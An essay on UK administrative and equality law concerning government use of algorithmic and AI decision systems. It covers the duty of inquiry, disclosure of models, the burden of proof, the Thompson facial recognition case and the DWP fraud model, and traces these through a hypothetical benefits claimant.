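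Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies this to officials who act on a recommendation from an AI system. Since February 2026, people subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing of personal data have had specific rights to information and human intervention. Those rights do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if the official relied heavily on the machine. Huq argues that such an official should examine whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case.

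Courts ordinarily judge such inquiries leniently. Under *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 High Court case about the reburial of Richard III, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the necessary information. It does not intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible.

Huq reports that Paul Craig doubts this is sufficient. In the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, Craig argues for a more demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where it threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can suffice because the information a rational decision requires depends on the circumstances. When an authority relies substantially on an AI recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become central.

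Huq is probably right about an authority that has made no inquiries. The disagreement matters more when the inquiries were poor. Suppose the supplier tells Ana's department that its model is right 94% of the time, and the department never asks whether that figure holds for foreign nationals. A judge applying the ordinary standard might decide that a reasonable department could have accepted the figure without asking more, while Craig's approach would give the judge more room to find the inquiry inadequate. The stricter test that Maxwell and Tomlinson see in *Bridges* is closer to Craig's position.

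### What the government must disclose

Two of the disclosure cases that Maxwell and Tomlinson cite concern what officials owe the individual. In *Doody*, the House of Lords required the Home Secretary to give life prisoners reasons for the minimum terms he set. In *Lumba*, the Supreme Court condemned the Home Office's use of an unpublished policy to detain foreign national prisoners when its published policy was different. Similar reasoning could help Ana learn that a model had flagged her, and perhaps what sort of factors it uses.

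Disclosing the model itself would help more. In *Ames*, a criminal defendant challenged the barristers' fees that the Legal Aid Agency had offered for his defence, and the High Court called the agency's refusal to disclose its fee calculator "untenable". *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*, by Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens, pairs this case with two Court of Appeal decisions. In *Eisai*, the court held that a drug company was entitled to a fully working copy of the model that a public body had used to assess whether its drugs were cost-effective. In *Savva*, the court said that a council had to publish and explain its tool for calculating personal care budgets.

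With a working copy of the fraud model, Ana's expert could enter her claim again with a different nationality and see whether the score changed. The expert would also need other people's data and the results of their investigations to measure group disadvantage. None of these three cases involved a system for catching wrongdoers, so the courts did not have to consider the argument that disclosure would help people cheat. The Dutch court did face that argument and left the risk models secret.

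Once a claim for judicial review begins, the duty of candour requires the public authority to fully explain the relevant facts to the court. Maxwell and Tomlinson cite *Hoareau*, a 2018 decision that set out the main principles. Tomlinson and colleagues question whether the duty is working well, since authorities largely police their own compliance. They point to the 2018 *Citizens UK* case about unaccompanied children seeking transfer from France, in which missing evidence had effectively misled the High Court on three material issues. The Court of Appeal found "a serious breach" of the duty, though not necessarily bad faith.

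Even a candid department cannot disclose an error rate it has never calculated, so the duty of inquiry has to come first. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025) proposes to address this by making algorithmic audits part of a reinforced duty of candour. An audit during a lawsuit would still come too late for people the system had already harmed.

Tomlinson and colleagues also want courts to reconsider the burden and standard of proof. Courts could adjust the standard to how opaque a system is, and work out when the government must start explaining the system. The researchers expect claimants to try new ways to gather evidence, such as sending a system repeated queries and comparing the answers. Gathering evidence this way could take longer than the three months claimants normally have to apply for judicial review. The researchers also mention a suggestion by Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, that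 courts could refer code to a neutral expert or an algorithm commission.

Maxwell and Tomlinson's best reason for making the government produce the evidence is that an automated system can easily record its own workings. But a department can lose this advantage if it doesn't keep those records. In their account of the EU Settlement Scheme, which decides whether EU citizens can stay in Britain after Brexit, the Home Office did not save the automated checks it ran on applicants' tax and benefit records, so nobody could audit them later. A duty to disclose would therefore need to come with a duty to keep suitable records.

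### Precaution before a system goes live

In *Experiments in Automating Immigration Systems* (2022), Maxwell and Tomlinson extend the argument beyond litigation. They examine the Settlement Scheme, voice recognition software used to detect cheating in English tests, and an algorithm that sorted visa applications by risk, and conclude that the government should take a precautionary approach to automation. The chapter *Category Errors* describes how the Home Office introduced the visa algorithm in 2015, faced public criticism in 2019 over its secrecy and possible discrimination, and suspended it in August 2020 as a legal challenge approached.

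In *Experimental automation in the UK immigration system*, an article for a human rights centre at New York University, Maxwell and Tomlinson write that the Home Office repeatedly adopts new systems with little evidence that they work and little thought about who might be harmed. When a system fails, they add, the courts can offer only unsatisfactory redress. Some students accused of cheating in the English tests were deported, and others spent years in court proving their innocence.

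Their article also discusses an algorithm that selects couples for investigation as possible sham marriages. The Home Office would not reveal the algorithm's eight criteria, but its own analysis showed that Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian and Albanian people failed the algorithm's test more often than some other nationalities. These failure rates are not error rates, so they do not show how often the algorithm was wrong about genuine couples. The department's figures are still closer to the evidence Ana needs than anything she could collect herself.

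## How the argument has been used and tested since 2020

Only one of three later works on the same problem cites Maxwell and Tomlinson's article, and not for its main argument about who should test algorithms. Krupiy (2024), in *The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010*, cites it for the point that the Act can be difficult to apply when AI produces unequal outcomes. She repeats an example from their explanation of how algorithms go wrong, in which software predicts accurately in one region but not in another. Region is not a protected characteristic, so people in the badly served region have no discrimination claim unless they can link the errors to a characteristic that is protected, such as race.

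Maxwell and Tomlinson look to the courts for a remedy, whereas Krupiy wants Parliament to revise the Act. She argues that its drafters assumed a direct link between a person, a protected characteristic and the treatment that person receives. But AI works from correlations, and it may penalise people for traits that resemble protected characteristics but have no provable link to them. She proposes broader definitions of "protected characteristic" and "group membership", along with several tests that judges could combine. She leaves the detailed drafting until after consultation with the affected communities.

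Broader definitions would let more people sue without giving them more evidence. Krupiy discusses a proposal by Hilde Weerts and colleagues to measure how well a variable such as postcode predicts a protected characteristic, and how much the model relies on that variable. If courts accepted this as proof of direct discrimination, Ana might not need error rates, but she would need access to the model, which the department controls.

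Sinclair's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) does not mention Maxwell and Tomlinson, but it is relevant to the trend they saw in 2020. She wrote it for an online forum on Yee-Fui Ng's book *Combatting the Code*, which compares how the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom regulate automated government decisions. She reports very few legal challenges to such decisions in the UK over ten years, although automation is widespread in government. No claimant has yet won in a UK court by relying on the data protection rights to be informed about automated decisions or to object to them. The Public Law Project asked two tribunals for the criteria the Home Office uses to identify possible sham marriages, and lost both times.

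Five years after the article, there were still hardly any cases from which to identify a trend. Sinclair leaves open whether the law is failing or officials are breaking it, as they have long done in other areas. She calls for research into what stops people from suing.

### A Supreme Court judge on the burden of explanation

Sales (2025) comes much closer to Maxwell and Tomlinson's position in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, who advise departments on these risks. Lord Sales suggests that courts could use the *Tameside* duty of inquiry to require "reasonable examination of the risks of bias" in any automated system a public body chooses. He does not cite *Bridges*, the equality duty or Maxwell and Tomlinson's article, but he does cite Tomlinson's article with Sheridan and Harkens on evidence in judicial review.

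That would lead to roughly the same result for Ana as *Bridges*, but on different legal grounds. Maxwell and Tomlinson had already linked the two duties, and their reading gains some support from the fact that a Supreme Court judge arrived at a similar duty without starting from the equality legislation. But Lord Sales suggested this only as something courts might do, and his lecture is not legally binding.

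He goes further on proof, saying that where there are signs of a systemic problem, courts might shift the burden to the public body to explain how its system operates and what results it produces beyond the claimant's own case. His reason is that the public body has the information. A support group's five similar stories could not prove that Ana's department stops Portuguese claimants more often, but they might be enough to shift that burden to the department. Ana would still have to persuade the court that the practice was unlawful.

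One of his examples, the *Abaco* case, is weaker than it looks because it does not show a court moving the burden of proof from one side to the other. An environmental group said that having to provide security for the other side's legal costs would stifle its claim. The Privy Council held that the group had failed to prove this, because it had given no information about supporters who might pay. The group had both the burden of proof and the information, whereas Ana has the burden but the department has the information.

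His procedural suggestions might help her more. He would prefer the duty of candour to apply before a claim begins when someone challenges an automated decision, because a claimant needs to know how the system works in order to get the court's permission to proceed. He also thinks judges should be more willing to extend the three-month time limit.

Lord Sales is wary of asking judges to decide whether a whole system is unfair. In the 2021 case *A*, the Supreme Court said that a general test of systemic unfairness provides no criterion for when a risk becomes unacceptable, and that courts are not well equipped for the statistical analysis it might require. This is a reason to frame a claim like Ana's as one of discrimination, since section 19 of the Equality Act at least sets out what the judge should look for.

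### Facial recognition returns to court

Lord Sales expected courts to need more expert evidence about automated systems. Five months later, the High Court refused to admit the claimants' expert reports in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition.

Police had stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer community worker, near London Bridge in February 2024 because the software matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sought judicial review. The police then replaced the policy and settled the part of the claim about the old one. The settlement included a payment to Thompson.

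The remaining claim was that the new policy of September 2024 left officers so much choice about where to put the cameras that it breached the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. The claimants did not rely on the equality duty or ask the judges to decide whether the software makes more mistakes with Black faces. However, their barrister, Dan Squires, who had also represented Bridges, suggested that the police might use the cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. The two judges, Holgate and Farbey, called this argument "no more than faintly asserted" and dismissed the whole claim, but they accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful on the ground the claimants had raised.

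The expert reports estimated how much of London the policy would let the police cover with cameras. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, first estimated that the police could put cameras in 85% of their district under the part of the policy dealing with crime hotspots. After the police criticised his method, he gave a figure of 62%. The police's model put the usable parts of the hotspots at 7.6% of London. The judges held that this evidence did not help them, because a policy can cover most of a city and still be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They also repeated an earlier warning that claims for judicial review rarely need expert evidence.

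The decision does not change the duty to test, because the claimants brought their case on a different ground and the High Court cannot overrule the Court of Appeal. The judges refused expert evidence after asking whether they needed it to resolve a point of public law. In a claim under the equality duty, a credible risk of bias that the police never examined would be part of that point. The refusal therefore does not necessarily rule out evidence like Anil Jain's on bias in facial recognition software, on which *Bridges* partly depended. But a claimant who wants to use a statistician has to choose a ground that makes the statistics relevant.

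The judgment adds nothing new for a claimant without data. Thompson's stop, like Ana's letter, is a single mistake and does not reveal an error rate, and software might well confuse a man with his brother whatever their race. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the regulator for equality law, intervened in the case. Its statistician found that the cameras had scanned 1,707,194 people in 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. The judgment gives no breakdown by sex or ethnicity, so these figures still do not allow the comparison that Constable Edgell could not make in South Wales.

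The Commission had also published guidance in September 2022 on how public bodies that use AI can meet the equality duty. The *Bridges* decision gave it ample reason to do so, even if no one there had read a case note about it.

### The benefits department tests its own model

The Department for Work and Pensions is the closest real counterpart to Ana's imagined department, and it did test one of its models for fairness. The model was used to detect possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. The department carried out an internal "fairness analysis" in February 2024. The Public Law Project obtained it under freedom of information law, and the Guardian reported on it that December. The analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in how the model selected people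 for investigation. The department had not analysed race or sex.

This would be much better evidence for Ana than general research on fraud models, because it concerns the actual system and her own characteristic, nationality. But the department did not reveal which nationalities the model wrongly selected more often, saying that fraudsters might exploit the details. The full figures might show that the model is harsher on Portuguese claimants or that it favours them. Still, the testing would give her a good reason, which she would otherwise lack, to ask a court to order their disclosure.

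The department thought it reasonable to keep using the model, partly because a member of staff made the final decision. The Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument in *Bridges*, but in that case South Wales Police had not measured whether their system was biased. The department had found a disparity by nationality and could at least say that it had considered whether human review was an adequate safeguard, but on race it was in much the same position as the police.

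In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the department how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion of referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it did not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and it gave no rates. The answer does not rule out a model that picks out claims for staff, who then decide what to do with them.

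Four weeks later, it emerged that the department was testing a model of roughly that kind. It selects Universal Credit claims for review, and the department says staff will make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). Researchers warned that the model might disadvantage some claimants.

Disadvantage is harder to define here than in Ana's case. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether people are getting the right amount, and that a claim the department flags as at risk of error may involve underpayment, overpayment or fraud. If the model selected more Portuguese claimants, the department could reply that a review is a neutral check from which some people gain. A useful test would therefore record how many of the selected claims in each group were correct, and whether anyone lost money or waited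 longer because of the review. The department would also have to review some claims at random to find out how many incorrect claims the model had missed in each group.

### Should the government have to disprove discrimination?

Parliament could require the other side to disprove discrimination when claimants cannot get the figures. In May 2023 the Labour MP Mick Whitley introduced a bill on AI at work which, Computer Weekly reported, would have required employers to prove that their algorithms did not discriminate. One submission to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed reversing the burden of proof to help victims of algorithmic discrimination obtain redress, and making bias assessments compulsory for high-risk systems.

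The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, published a more detailed proposal in April 2024. Its *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* would amend section 136 of the Equality Act and give employers a defence to discrimination claims. To decide whether the defence succeeds, an employment tribunal would have to consider, among other things, how far the employer had followed official guidance on auditing AI systems for discrimination before using them for high-risk decisions. Employers would therefore have a reason to test their systems early. Ana could not use a rule for employers against a benefits department, but Parliament could write a similar one for public functions.

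Lord Leggatt's objection in *Efobi* to claims based on mere assertion is one argument against reversing the burden of proof. Another is that a public body would have to prove a negative about many groups at once, when chance alone produces gaps between them. Suppose Ana's department compares 40 nationalities, each with 100 honest claimants, and its model wrongly stops honest claimants at an underlying rate of 5% whatever their nationality. For any one nationality, there is about a 3% chance that the model will wrongly stop ten or more people, at least double the underlying rate. Across all 40, the department should expect about one nationality to show a gap that large by chance, and someone from that group could sue. Collecting more data would help with large groups, but some groups will always be small.

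The two sides could also disagree about the right measure, as Edgell's figures for men and women illustrate. To defend itself on every characteristic, a department would need to ask claimants about their ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and some claimants would reasonably refuse to answer. Some departments might stop using the software and return to officers' hunches, which are harder to check and not obviously fairer.

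These objections are strongest against a rule that puts the whole burden on the public body from the start. They matter less if the body can rely on a competent test, or if it has to explain its system only after the claimant points to signs of a problem, as Lord Sales suggests. But making an audit a complete defence would be risky, because a department could follow every piece of guidance and still wrongly stop Portuguese claimants three times as often as others. Ana would then lose even if she had figures showing the disparity. It would be safer to treat a good audit as evidence and still make the department justify any gap.

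The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a broader reform in its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It called for an AI Bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for the others. The report's summary does not mention the burden of proof. The committee particularly criticised technology companies' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to identify risks.

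New duties on developers could fill a gap that *Bridges* left. If the law required developers to test their products and hand over the results, police forces would no longer have to negotiate for those results. Public bodies should still run their own tests, because error rates can change depending on where a product is used and on whom.

A regulator could demand error rates before anyone had suffered a loss, which no claimant can do, but it might not use that power. Sinclair notes that the Information Commissioner, who already has strong powers over data protection, issued no enforcement notices and only two fines under the data protection rules in 2024/25, while the German and Spanish authorities each issued more than 200. In its report of a committee hearing in February 2026, Computer Weekly said that at least 13 UK regulators already have some responsibility for AI and concluded that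 they needed more money and closer cooperation.

Before the committee reported, the government had said that the existing framework should regulate AI. Its response to the report was due by 14 November 2026. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, ten organisations complained to the prime minister that the government had not responded. The signatories included the Public Law Project, where Maxwell and Tomlinson worked when they wrote their article.
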